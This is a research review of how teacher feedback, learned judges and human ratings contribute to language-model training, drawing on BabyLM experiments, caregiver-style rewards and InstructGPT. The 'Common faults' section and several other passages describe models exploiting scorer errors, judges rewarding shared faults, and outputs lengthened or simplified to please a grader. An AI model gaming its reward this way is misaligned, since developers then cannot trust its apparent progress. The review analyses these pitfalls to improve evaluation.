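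An automatic score doesn't guarantee success either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models could run experiments and measure the gain, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Each attempt used a lot of resources, and a score doesn't show what to try next. Part of the difference between verifiable and open-ended tasks is therefore how many attempts are practical, which can range from a few to millions.

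Performance on open-ended work is improving, too. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how AI agents perform on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and graphic design. Human evaluators compare the agents' work with a paid professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%, though it still fell short on most projects.

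### Whether learned judges could close the gap

Developers can reply that a task needs a reliable judge, but that the judge doesn't have to be a simple program. R1's last training round already relied partly on learned judges. Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes a method for keeping such a judge accurate. The model grades its own open-ended answers against written criteria, and its developers keep training it as a judge on tasks with verifiable results. They hope that what it learns from judging those tasks will carry over to work that nobody can check automatically.

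How far this generalizes is uncertain. Hong found that models rated their own output above better human work. A judge model with that bias would reward the faults it shares with the model being trained, and further training would make those faults more common. AI feedback also still depends on people, who wrote the criteria or supplied the comparisons the judge learned from.

Silver and Sutton would rely on measured consequences, but somebody has to choose what to measure. Their fitness adviser could raise a user's step count while making the user miserable. They propose using people's reports of how satisfied they are to adjust which measurements count towards the reward. A small amount of human feedback would then guide a large amount of independent learning, so even their agent would need people to respond to it.

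## How the contribution of feedback and social partners is measured

A model often scores higher after training with a teacher, but this doesn't show that the teacher's responses to the model caused the improvement. The training also adds text and computation, and the teacher may provide information the model has never seen, such as the answers. Any of these could raise the score even if the teacher ignored everything the model did.

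*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic scoring, describes reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. The model's score on the MATH-500 test rose by 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers, and by 21.4 points when the rewards were random. Other model families improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 test. Comparing only Qwen's MATH-500 scores before and after training would therefore have given the misleading impression that random rewards teach mathematics.

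Researchers disagree about the cause. Qwen's pretraining data probably included the test problems, since the model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The training method may also have strengthened behaviors that Qwen already had. On calculations that could not have been in the pretraining data, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

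### Matching the text and the computation

The simplest remedy is to give a comparison model the same amount of text and computation but no teacher. An exact match is hard to achieve, as shown by the rules of BabyLM, a yearly challenge to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) introduced a track for learning through interaction. Student models may train on at most 100 million words and pass over them at most ten times, but their teacher can be a pretrained model that was trained on far more text. The limits therefore cover the students' training text but not the teacher's. In the first challenge, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), text used to train any auxiliary model counted towards the same 100 million words.

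Computation is harder to match than word count. The organisers explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) that they don't cap computation, partly because counting operations takes more technical skill than counting words. But models trained with more computation tended to score higher in 2024, so a student model could outscore other models just by training for longer.

The comparison model should also practise the same kind of task. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a teacher that commented on its wrong answers. They trained other copies without conversation, either on problems and solutions or with ordinary reinforcement learning. All the methods improved the model's first answers about equally, so that gain came from practice on mathematics. The copy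 trained in conversation did better than the others only on later attempts, after the teacher had commented.

### Responses unconnected to the learner's behaviour

A yoked control keeps the responses but removes their connection to what the learner did, as in Goldstein's experiment with babbling infants. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes one such control for artificial agents that receive messages. The agent receives the messages from one other episode, matched step by step, so they still form a coherent sequence. Random messages would be a worse control because they would also remove the messages' structure.

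Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, ran a yoked experiment on pairs of identical copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The copies played a game in which they chose A or B twice. In each pair, one copy usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. Schulz then trained both copies on a new task. The copy whose rewards had depended on its choices learned faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 points.

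Using identical copies of a model avoids a bias that the psychologist Russell Church identified in 1964 in experiments on yoked animals, where one animal's behaviour determines the outcomes that both animals receive. Those outcomes suit that animal better than its partner, and testing more pairs doesn't remove the bias.

However, the contingent and yoked copies had practised different answers. The contingent copies chose B and then A in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while the yoked copies did so in only 634. Schulz therefore trained further copies to imitate the contingent copies' answers without their rewards. These gained 3.35 points more than copies with no reward training, compared with 3.81 for the contingent copies, so practising those answers could explain most of the advantage.

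A second experiment removed this difference by fixing the answers in advance. Both twins trained on the same answers, in the same order, with the same number of rewards, but only one twin's rewards consistently followed a particular answer. That twin learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.7 points on average. Schulz leaves open whether the rewards had to follow the answers, or whether any training that pushed consistently in one direction would have worked. A program assigned the rewards, so the experiment tests only contingency, not anything else a partner might contribute.

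For ordinary reinforcement learning, random rewards can serve as the control. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that rewards drawn independently of the answers carry no information about which answers are correct. They then tested correct and random rewards on OLMo 2 at successive points in its training. Late in pretraining, correct rewards raised its accuracy on arithmetic problems by 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3, so about 75 points depended on the rewards being correct. After another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, random rewards added 26.8 points on average. The apparent effect of a reward therefore depends heavily on which model is trained with it.

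A shuffled or made-up response can also be informative by accident. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), a model received messages about its reward while it worked on a question. Made-up messages led to lower accuracy than real ones but higher accuracy than no messages. One suggested reason is that on hard questions, which the model always gets wrong, a made-up report of failure happens to be true and prompts the model to reconsider.

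### Changing the teacher, then removing it

Researchers can test whether the source of feedback matters by changing the source and keeping everything else the same. If a program that reports only "right" or "wrong" helps as much as a person, the student didn't need the person's understanding. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) defines the teacher's private knowledge as everything available to the teacher but not to the student. This may be an answer key, the results of a test program or whatever a larger model learned in pretraining. Klissarov and colleagues used a copy of the same model as the teacher and gave it the solution, so the teacher's advantage could not come from greater general ability.

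In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) varied the kind of feedback. They pretrained small models on speech addressed to children, then trained copies with rewards based on different ways caregivers respond, such as asking for clarification or reusing the child's sentence structure. They also trained copies with an idealised reward that directly targeted grammatical errors. This makes a poor result for caregiver feedback easier to interpret, because the training method could have been at fault if even the idealised reward hadn't helped.

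Testing the student alone shows how much it retains without the teacher. Studies of simulated agents sometimes combine such tests in a cultural transmission score, which compares how well an agent performs while an expert is present, after the expert has left, and when there is no expert. Testing the student alone also avoids a problem with measuring performance during a conversation, where each turn gives the student another attempt. The number of problems solved would rise over five turns even if the teacher said nothing useful, just as pass@k rises with k.

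Feedback on particular problems may also teach the student to solve only those problems. Cook and colleagues therefore trained models on mathematics and tested them on coding, and vice versa. The students still had a teacher during these tests, so the results can show that a student has become better at using feedback in general, but not that it has become better at programming without a teacher.

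### Gains in units of pretraining

Points on different tests are hard to compare, so it helps to ask how much more pretraining would have produced the same gain. If S(D) is the score of a model pretrained on D tokens without feedback, and feedback raises that model's score to F, the equivalent amount of pretraining is the D′ for which

S(D′) = F

If each doubling of the text adds three points, then feedback that adds six points has the same effect as two doublings, or four times as much text.

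Model size can serve the same purpose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. As with LIMA, this shows which answers people preferred, not how much each model knew.

Mao and colleagues' results show how unstable it can be to convert gains from feedback into equivalent amounts of pretraining text. After OLMo 2 had been pretrained on 34 billion tokens, correct rewards added only 0.4 points to its arithmetic score. After 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still scored only 2.5% before training with rewards, but correct rewards then added 79.5 points. Trillions of tokens had barely raised the score, so no sensible amount of the same text would have matched that gain. Two versions of the model that started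 at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs, so the starting score can't be used to predict how much feedback will add.

### A worked example

This invented example combines several of the controls. All the students start with the same pretraining.

| Condition | Score | Change from the row above | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 50 | | |
| Matched extra text and computation | 54 | +4 | More training |
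| Shuffled teacher responses | 57 | +3 | What the teacher's messages contain |
| Contingent teacher responses | 63 | +6 | Responses that fit the student's attempts |
| The same student, teacher withdrawn | 61 | −2 | Loss of help during the test |

Of the 13-point gain, four points come from more text and computation, and three from messages that would have helped whatever the student did. Those three points include any knowledge the teacher passed on. A researcher who only compared results before and after would credit the teacher with all 13 points.

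Contingent responses, which fit the student's attempts, account for the next six points, but the student loses two of those when the teacher is withdrawn. It therefore keeps about four points from these responses, less than a third of the original 13. This assumes that the student with shuffled responses would also score 57 without its teacher, so a careful experimenter would test that student without its teacher too.

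The subtraction also assumes that the effects of the causes add together. If a teacher helps more once a student has read more, the shares credited to teaching and reading depend on which one the experimenter adds first.

Chance could easily produce differences this small. On 500 questions, two equally good students who each get about 60% right will typically differ by around three points if they answer different questions. Giving both the same questions reduces this error, but results also vary between training runs. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, four of the eight runs reached 59% or more and accounted for most of the 26.8-point average gain from random rewards.

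### How much information ratings contain

Counting bits gives an upper limit on how much information people's ratings can give a model. A ranking of several answers can carry more than the one bit in a choice between two. There are K! ways to rank K answers without ties, so the limit is log₂(K!) bits per ranking. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,207 training prompts.

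| Answers per prompt | Pairs | Maximum bits per ranking | Maximum for all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 19 kilobytes |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 77 kilobytes |

The true limit lies between these totals, because the number of answers varied. Counting every pair as a separate bit would give too high a figure, because if a rater puts A above B and B above C, the choice between A and C adds no information. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties, which allow more possible rankings and would raise the range to about 26 to 94 kilobytes. However, they dropped the tied pairs when they trained the reward model.

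Much of this information reflects the individual rater. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so if both answers are equally likely to win, one rater's choice gives only about 0.15 bits of information about another's. The count also leaves out the roughly 12,700 demonstrations, which could easily contain more information than the rankings.

Automatic scores have a similar limit. Morris and colleagues point out that k attempts marked right or wrong provide at most k bits per prompt. They provide less when the outcome is predictable; if a model succeeds 5% of the time, each mark carries about 0.29 bits on average. A teacher that scores every token can provide more, and *SRPO* (2026) argues that its signal grows with the length of the answer. But *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that many of these token scores change the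 student in nearly the same way, so counting them overstates what it can learn.

Tens of kilobytes may be enough to adapt a pretrained model, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues often did so with programs of a similar size. But the limit applies only to the information in the ratings, and a model can discover much more through practice, as the robot that learned a backflip did. After fitting the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 practice episodes on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

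Such practice can produce knowledge that is new to the learner. In standard information theory, a deterministic calculation cannot meaningfully add information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this result assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. The rules of its games and its learning method are short, yet training produced a large network that plays better than any person. An observer with unlimited computing power could have worked out the best moves from the rules, but a real learner has to do the calculations to find out. A small number of ratings therefore doesn't show that feedback taught little, or that the model already had the ability.

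### Common faults

When the source of a model's training feedback also evaluates the model, over-optimisation can look like progress. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers generally cannot tell from what they observe during training when a model is exploiting the scorer's mistakes, so they need separate checks of correctness. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original raters did. However, the new raters came from the same vendors as the original ones, so this result doesn't establish that people in general would agree.

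A teacher that has the answer can give it away. Klissarov and colleagues searched the teacher's messages for the solution and used a model to look for less obvious leaks. Together, these checks flagged 0.3% of cases. They might miss a teacher that explained nearly every step and left the student to do the last sum. A stronger teacher can also pass on methods the student has never seen, so using a copy of the student as the teacher is a useful control.

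Output length can distort the results in either direction. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, rewards based on caregivers' warmth led the models to produce longer utterances, which can contain more grammatical errors, so the researchers controlled for length when they compared the rewards. With a judge that prefers long answers, the added length could look like an improvement.

A standard benchmark may also miss a skill that models learned from feedback. None of the caregiver rewards reliably helped Liu and colleagues' models on tests that compare a grammatical sentence with a slightly altered, ungrammatical one, but some made the sentences the models wrote more grammatical. The idealised reward improved results on both measures, so the tests could detect at least some kinds of progress. The models may have learned to produce safer sentences without learning general rules, or the tests may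 cover different errors from the ones the models made.

Tests of current ability can also miss a change in how fast a model learns. For two of the four answer patterns that Schulz's copies later had to learn, the copies with contingent rewards started behind their yoked counterparts but were ahead after four updates. A test given before those updates would have favoured the slower learners.

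## Whether a teacher helps a language model that starts from nothing

Chatbots are trained on so much text before anyone responds to them that researchers struggle to tell what they learned from the responses. Small language models trained from random parameters make this easier to study, because researchers can choose all of their training text, then give one copy of a model a teacher and another copy only text. Researchers can also keep the amount of text close to what a child hears, to test whether responsive partners help explain why children need so little language to learn it.

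### A budget of 100 million words

Much of this work comes from the BabyLM challenge, whose main "strict" track limits entrants to 100 million words of text. The organisers supply a corpus of that size, mostly speech to young children, children's books, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

In 2025 the organisers added an interaction track, in which a second model could act as a teacher. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules. The teacher could score the student's output, comment on it or write new text in response. The teacher's words counted towards the student's 100 million, and the student could write no more than 100 million words of its own. The student could not have access to the teacher's internal states or word probabilities, which would have let it copy the teacher directly. The largest teacher allowed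 was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

The organisers also built a baseline that learned from corrections. The student, a small GPT-2 model, received the first half of a passage and wrote a continuation. The teacher then revised the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student first trained on the corrected passage as ordinary text, then trained to prefer the teacher's version to its own. This cycle ran for 20 rounds, each with a new portion of the corpus.

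| Model | Teacher | Language tasks | Similarity to people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2, organisers' baseline | Corrects passages | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-2, winner of the interaction track | Scores stories | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | None | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

Charpentier and colleagues found that scores were generally higher in the strict track and concluded that interaction was not yet as effective as pretraining on ordinary text. But comparing the tracks makes the teachers look less effective than they were, because GPT-BERT has a different design from the other models and learns to fill in missing words as well as predict the next one. The plain GPT-2 is a fairer comparison, since the two students with teachers used the same kind of network.

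The teachers made little difference. Compared with that model, both students did slightly worse on language tasks and slightly better on tests of similarity to people, which include whether words a model rates as unlikely also slow down human readers. The second result deserves little weight, because one of the tests compares the order in which models and children learn words. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) found that, for its own models, this test relied on only one to five words.

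The organisers dropped the separate interaction track in 2026. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* says that too few teams had entered and that no interaction entry had outperformed the models submitted to the strict track. The second reason is slightly overstated, since the interaction winner averaged 37.6 and the two strict-track winners averaged 36.6 and 35.5. However, another text-only model reached 39.0, and every version of GPT-BERT passed 40.

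Entrants may still use a teacher in the remaining text tracks, and the correction model is still one of the baselines. The organisers removed toxic material from the corpus because student models in the interaction track had sometimes produced hate speech, which made it hard to sustain long conversations with a teacher.

### Learning words from attempts and examples

A teacher helps most clearly by speeding up word learning. In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) trained a GPT-2 student from random parameters. Three of every four training steps were ordinary text prediction. In the fourth, the student read the first five tokens of a sentence and completed it. A teacher with the same design, already trained for 100,000 steps, completed the same sentence. The student then learned from both versions by reinforcement learning.

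The reward depended on the student's "age", measured in training steps. Ma and colleagues collected over 2.5 million pieces of text that the teacher had produced at different points in its own training, and trained another model to guess the step from the text. The reward was

r = log(n̂/n)

where n is the student's current step and n̂ is the step at which a model would normally write text of that quality. A student that wrote at step 500 as well as models usually do at step 5,000 earned a positive reward. If it still wrote that way at step 50,000, the reward was negative.

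To decide when the student had learned a word, the researchers tracked its surprisal, −log₂ P(word), which falls as the model gets better at predicting the word in context. They counted a word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from its highest to its lowest level, and reported the step as a base-10 logarithm. They also averaged the results over stricter thresholds, up to 95% of the way. These are the figures for common words when the student trained on the BabyLM corpus:

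| Training | Halfway threshold | Average over thresholds from 50% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2.94 (870 steps) | 3.18 (1,510 steps) |
| Text and the student's own attempts | 2.90 (790 steps) | 3.20 (1,580 steps) |
| Text and the teacher's examples | 2.60 (400 steps) | 3.15 (1,410 steps) |
| Text, attempts and examples | 2.10 (126 steps) | 2.95 (890 steps) |

With attempts and examples together, the student got halfway to knowing a word about seven times sooner than the text-only student. Averaged over the stricter thresholds, it was only 1.7 times faster. By the end of training, the text-only student had caught up in vocabulary, and the two did equally well on tests of language understanding.

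Without examples, scores on the student's own attempts were almost useless, as expected for a model that starts out writing nonsense. Examples alone helped, though usually less than examples and scored attempts together. In one of the four comparisons, on words typical of young children in a corpus of books, examples alone gave the better average, 2.97 against 3.11 (lower is better).

Ma and colleagues also stopped the teacher from using 40 chosen words, and the student learned those words more slowly. It learned the ones that were common in the book corpus more slowly than a student with no teacher did, probably because it spent a quarter of its steps on sentences that never contained them. So the teacher helped partly by giving the student more practice with particular words.

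The researchers call this corrective feedback, but the teacher never saw the student's attempt and completed the same five tokens whatever the student had written. Only the score depended on the attempt, and it came from another model. The experiment is good evidence that a beginner learns faster from its own attempts alongside good examples, but it provides little evidence about whether the examples need to respond to those attempts.

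Practice may matter more for some words than for others. How well the student predicted function words, such as "the" and "of", correlated more strongly with how often it had used them than with how often they appeared in the corpus. For nouns, corpus frequency had the stronger correlation. These correlations don't show that practice caused the learning, because a model will also use a word more often once it has learned it.

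### One million words of scores

The winner of the interaction track learned from scores alone, but only after a lot of reading. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, first pretrained GPT-2 students on up to 900 million words, counting repeated passes over the same 90 million. Each student then wrote 331,200 short stories from the same fairy-tale opening. Llama 3.1 rated every story from 0 to 3 on readability, coherence and creativity. Apart from the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the reward was

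R = [(s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/9 + 0.4 · L/100] / 1.4

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three ratings and L is the story's length in tokens, up to 100.

The student that had read 90 million words finished with an average rating of 2.3 out of 9, higher than a student that had read 500 million words and had no teacher. Mayer Martins and colleagues concluded that one million words of interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million extra words of text.

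The million words seem to be the ratings, since three ratings for each of 331,200 stories come to about 994,000. The saving in text is therefore more impressive, but the student had to write about 20 million words to get those ratings. This practice took 20 hours on a graphics processor, whereas pretraining on all 900 million words took less than ten. A developer with plenty of text would have done better to pretrain on it.

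The same model also gave the rewards and the final grades, so a student that learned to write what Llama 3.1 rates highly would score well whether or not its stories had improved. The researchers chose this teacher partly because its ratings agreed best with their own view of the stories, but they left a fuller check against human ratings to later work. An average of 2.3 out of 9 means the typical story earned less than one point on each criterion.

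Scores on tests that did not involve the teacher changed much less. The largest improvement was in entity tracking, where a model must work out what a box contains after a series of moves. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1% for the student trained on the most text. Grammar and most other abilities stayed about the same, and results on a group of language-understanding tasks fell by 0.7 points.

The gain in entity tracking may not be real, although it makes sense because keeping track of characters and objects is useful in a story. Padovani and colleagues trained copies of another small model with four different rewards, none aimed at entity tracking, and the copies' scores on this test ranged from 16.2% to 36.0%. A three-point change in one model is small compared with that range.

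### Learning to hold a conversation

Children hear conversation from the beginning, so Padovani and colleagues pretrained a model only on conversations between children and caregivers. They took 10 million words from CHILDES, a large collection of transcripts. The model learned little of the grammar that standard tests cover. It scored 56% on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50%. The organisers' correction baseline scored 72%, but it had trained on ten times as much text, which was also much more varied.

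The dialogue model was better than the baseline at telling a child's real reply to a caregiver from one taken from another conversation, choosing correctly 64.3% of the time compared with 58.1%. Padovani and colleagues then trained it on 18,000 pairs of real and random replies, with the real one as the preferred answer, and its score on new pairs rose to 68.4%. With about 8,000 test pairs, sampling error is only around half a point, so the rise is unlikely to be due to which pairs were in the test. When Llama wrote the preferred replies instead of children, the score reached only 64.9%.

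This preference training improved the model's sense of conversation, but both replies in each pair came from someone else, so the model got no feedback on its own replies. The researchers also tried four rewards that depended on the model's own replies: word overlap with a reply by Llama, similarity in meaning to that reply, a rating by another model, and the probability Llama assigned to the model's reply. All four lowered the dialogue score, to between 60.6% and 63.7%. These results favour giving the model more transcripts over giving it a teacher. However, Padovani and colleagues describe the work as a pilot and did little tuning, and some training runs were unstable, so better versions of these rewards might work.

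Having a teacher rewrite the student's replies directly has worked better. Small models often converse poorly. When researchers asked BabyLlama, an earlier BabyLM entry, what it liked to do in summer, it repeated the question, said that winter was about to begin and added that the months were "hotter and colder". In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model rewrote a student's replies to fit the conversation better and repeat less. The student then trained to prefer the rewritten versions, and its replies became more grammatical and more cohesive. Having the teacher also adapt its language to the student's level added little.

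### Which reactions from caregivers help

Parents rarely correct grammar outright. They more often say "huh?", carry on the conversation or sound pleased, and researchers have long debated whether children can learn grammar from these reactions. Liu and colleagues tested each kind of reaction separately in the caregiver experiment described earlier. Doing this with real children would be impractical and arguably unethical.

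They trained reward models on CHILDES to predict, from a child's sentence, how a caregiver would react. The predicted reaction to each of the student's sentences then served as its reward. The researchers repeated each condition with different random starting points and used a classifier to judge the results. The table shows the change in the share of grammatical sentences, in percentage points, after allowing for sentence length and invented words:

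| Caregiver reaction behind the reward | After 1 million words of text | After 10 million words of text |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Does not need to ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledges the child ("okay") | +1.7 (could be chance) | +1.7 (could be chance) |
| Stays close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |
| Responds warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |

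Rewarding a learner when an adult reuses its sentence structure probably helps because adults speak grammatically. If a child says "I eat" and the mother answers "Mommy eats too", she has repeated a grammatical pattern. She is less likely to repeat an ungrammatical one, so the reward favours good sentences even though she isn't trying to teach grammar.

Using closeness to the child's meaning as a reward may have done harm for a similar reason. Caregivers often correct a faulty sentence while keeping its meaning, as when a child says "he a lion" and hears "yes, he is a lion". A reward model that scores only how closely the meanings match will reward the faulty sentence. Reducing the reply to a single number discards the correction in the caregiver's words.

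The rewards changed more than grammar. Rewarding closeness in meaning, for example, produced more varied vocabulary, and Liu and colleagues suggest that different reactions may support different parts of language learning.

### Better sentences without better grammar scores

Some of the caregiver rewards made sentences more grammatical without reliably raising scores on two grammar tests, BLiMP and Zorro, a similar test restricted to words that children hear. An earlier study of clarification requests, *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, also found more grammatical sentences but unchanged test scores. Story ratings barely changed BLiMP scores either, and Padovani and colleagues' model stayed between 55% and 57% after every kind of further training they tried. They also describe a game in which a student model had to summarise a passage well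 enough for another model to answer a question about it. The game changed how the student wrote but not its scores on linguistic tests.

One explanation is that a model can produce better sentences by avoiding difficult ones, without learning any more grammar. Liu and colleagues' student attempted sentences like "have you not any other little boys?" before training on reuse of structure, and produced sentences such as "he is a turtle" and "I am a monkey" afterwards. A score for a whole sentence encourages this because it doesn't show which word was wrong, whereas text prediction gives the model a separate signal for every word.

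On this reading, feedback at this scale mostly elicits abilities the model already has. It changes which of its possible sentences the model produces, while the model learns grammar from text. Ma and colleagues' student models did learn words sooner, but they learned them from examples that were also text.

Defenders of feedback can reply that the tests measure the wrong things. BLiMP covers constructions that interest linguists, such as the limits on which parts of a sentence a speaker can ask about. These overlap only partly with the errors young children make when they speak, such as leaving out the subject. Reinforcement learning can only discourage mistakes the model makes, so it might teach the model much about missing subjects and nothing about BLiMP's constructions. Liu and colleagues also cite work in which the kind of text a model was trained on affected the sentences it produced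 more than its scores on sentence pairs like BLiMP's, so a gap between production and test scores can evidently appear without any feedback.

This reply is partly convincing, although Liu and colleagues' idealised reward did raise scores on both tests. But its reward model was trained on the tests' own sentences, so it probably penalised exactly the errors the tests contain. No caregiver could be expected to do that, so the result is better seen as an upper limit than as a fair standard for the other rewards.

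Liu and colleagues propose building new tests from the errors that children and models make. Such a test could show whether a student model has learned a rule or only avoids sentences where it might break the rule. Suppose a reward has made missing subjects rarer in the student's output. If the student has learned that English sentences need subjects, it should also give a low probability to new sentences without them, including long and unfamiliar ones that it would never have produced. If it has only switched to safe patterns, the probabilities it gives to sentences without subjects should hardly change.

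### How much reading has to come first

A student also seems to need a minimum amount of earlier training on text before feedback on its own output helps, but that amount varies widely between experiments. Liu and colleagues got noisy results from students trained on 100,000 words, because these students often produced strings that were not words. Results were much more consistent from a million words upwards. In the storytelling experiment, the student trained on 20 million words hardly improved, and Mayer Martins and colleagues put the threshold between 20 and 50 million. Salhan and colleagues found that students trained on fewer than 100 million words struggled to keep a conversation going with a teacher.

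These thresholds probably depend on the task. Saying a short sentence to a toddler takes much less language than writing a story, and a conversation requires the student to follow what someone else says. In each case, the student has to do the task well occasionally before it can learn from a score. The student with 20 million words received a rating near zero for almost every story, so the ratings barely distinguished better stories from worse ones. It mainly learned to write longer stories. Under the reward formula, a worthless story of 100 tokens earns about 0.29, as much as a very short one that gets 3.6 of the 9 points.

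The student model that benefited most from ratings had been trained on 90 million words, and students trained on much more gained less. Feedback may therefore be most useful after a model can do a task badly but before training on more text has made it good at the task. Ma and colleagues' student may fit this pattern too, because although it had a teacher from the start, it gained almost nothing from scores on its attempts until the teacher also supplied examples.

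### Teachers that are also models

Almost none of these student models learned from a person. Llama corrected the passages and rated the stories, and a trained GPT-2 completed the sentences for Ma and colleagues. The challenge's word limit doesn't count the text the teacher was trained on, so a student that improves may have received some of that text in condensed form. A child's caregiver has nothing comparable to pass on.

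Liu and colleagues came closer to the feedback real caregivers give, but they trained their reward models on adults' responses to other children. The models also scored each sentence without its context, so "He is a turtle" received the same reward whether or not there was a turtle in the room, though a parent would notice the difference. Liu and colleagues note that caregivers also respond through tone, gaze and gesture, which the rewards did not include.

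*BabyStories* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an exception because it used human feedback. The researchers pretrained two sizes of GPT-2 on a small corpus and then trained them to write better stories. The larger model did better at storytelling after this training, which may mean that larger models can make more use of feedback, though the researchers said more experiments were needed. According to Padovani and colleagues, the training did not improve the models' scores on standard tests but did make them better starting points for learning other tasks.

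Whether a responsive teacher is better than an unresponsive one is still largely untested at this scale. The main comparisons in the word-learning, storytelling, dialogue and caregiver experiments do not include a yoked control. The organisers' correction baseline would be easy to adapt to include one. One student would continue a passage and receive the teacher's revision of that continuation, as it does now. Another would receive a continuation of the same passage that the teacher had written for a different student. Both would receive equally good text from the same teacher, but only the first student's text would be based on what that student had written.

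## What human ratings add, and whether other judges can replace them

Human ratings first greatly improved language models in summarisation, where good work is easier to recognise than to define. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Raters chose the better summary in each of 64,832 pairs, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

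Raters compared the models' summaries with those that the posts' authors had written. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won 61% of these comparisons, while a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries won 43%. The feedback models gained part of this advantage by writing longer summaries that covered more of the post. Controlling for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points, but a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model still won about 65% of its comparisons. It also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, so it had learned more than how to summarise Reddit posts.

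The quality of the ratings mattered a great deal. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an earlier attempt with 60,000 labels. OpenAI asked the raters only to ensure accuracy, so the raters preferred sentences copied whole from the post, and the model learned to copy. For the later study, the researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a chat room and kept checking their work. Raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

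The experiment lacks an important control, a model trained to imitate high-quality summaries. The raters worked for thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. The imitation models learned instead from whatever summaries Reddit users had written. Training on feedback clearly beat imitating these ordinary summaries, but it might not have beaten imitating excellent ones.

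InstructGPT applied the same method to the many kinds of requests that OpenAI's customers made. About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers, and all their rankings would fit in less than 100 kilobytes. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT, which was the same size as GPT-3, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples of good answers in its prompt. Training the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

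### Better answers without new knowledge

InstructGPT improved most at doing what the user had asked. It more often followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This improvement is valuable, but it doesn't require the model to learn new facts.

The model also followed some instructions in French and answered questions about code, although more than 96% of the training data was in English and little of it was code. Pretraining must have supplied most of the French. The raters seem to have taught a general habit of following instructions, which the model could apply to what it already knew. Ouyang and colleagues give examples of this but did not measure how often it happened.

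Raters' preferences did not always match the models' accuracy. Most InstructGPT models gave more truthful answers than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions likely to elicit common misconceptions. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, even though raters preferred it to a much larger GPT-3.

Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on standard tests of reading comprehension, choosing a sensible continuation, and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. The model then beat GPT-3 at choosing continuations but still scored below it on translation and two reading tests.

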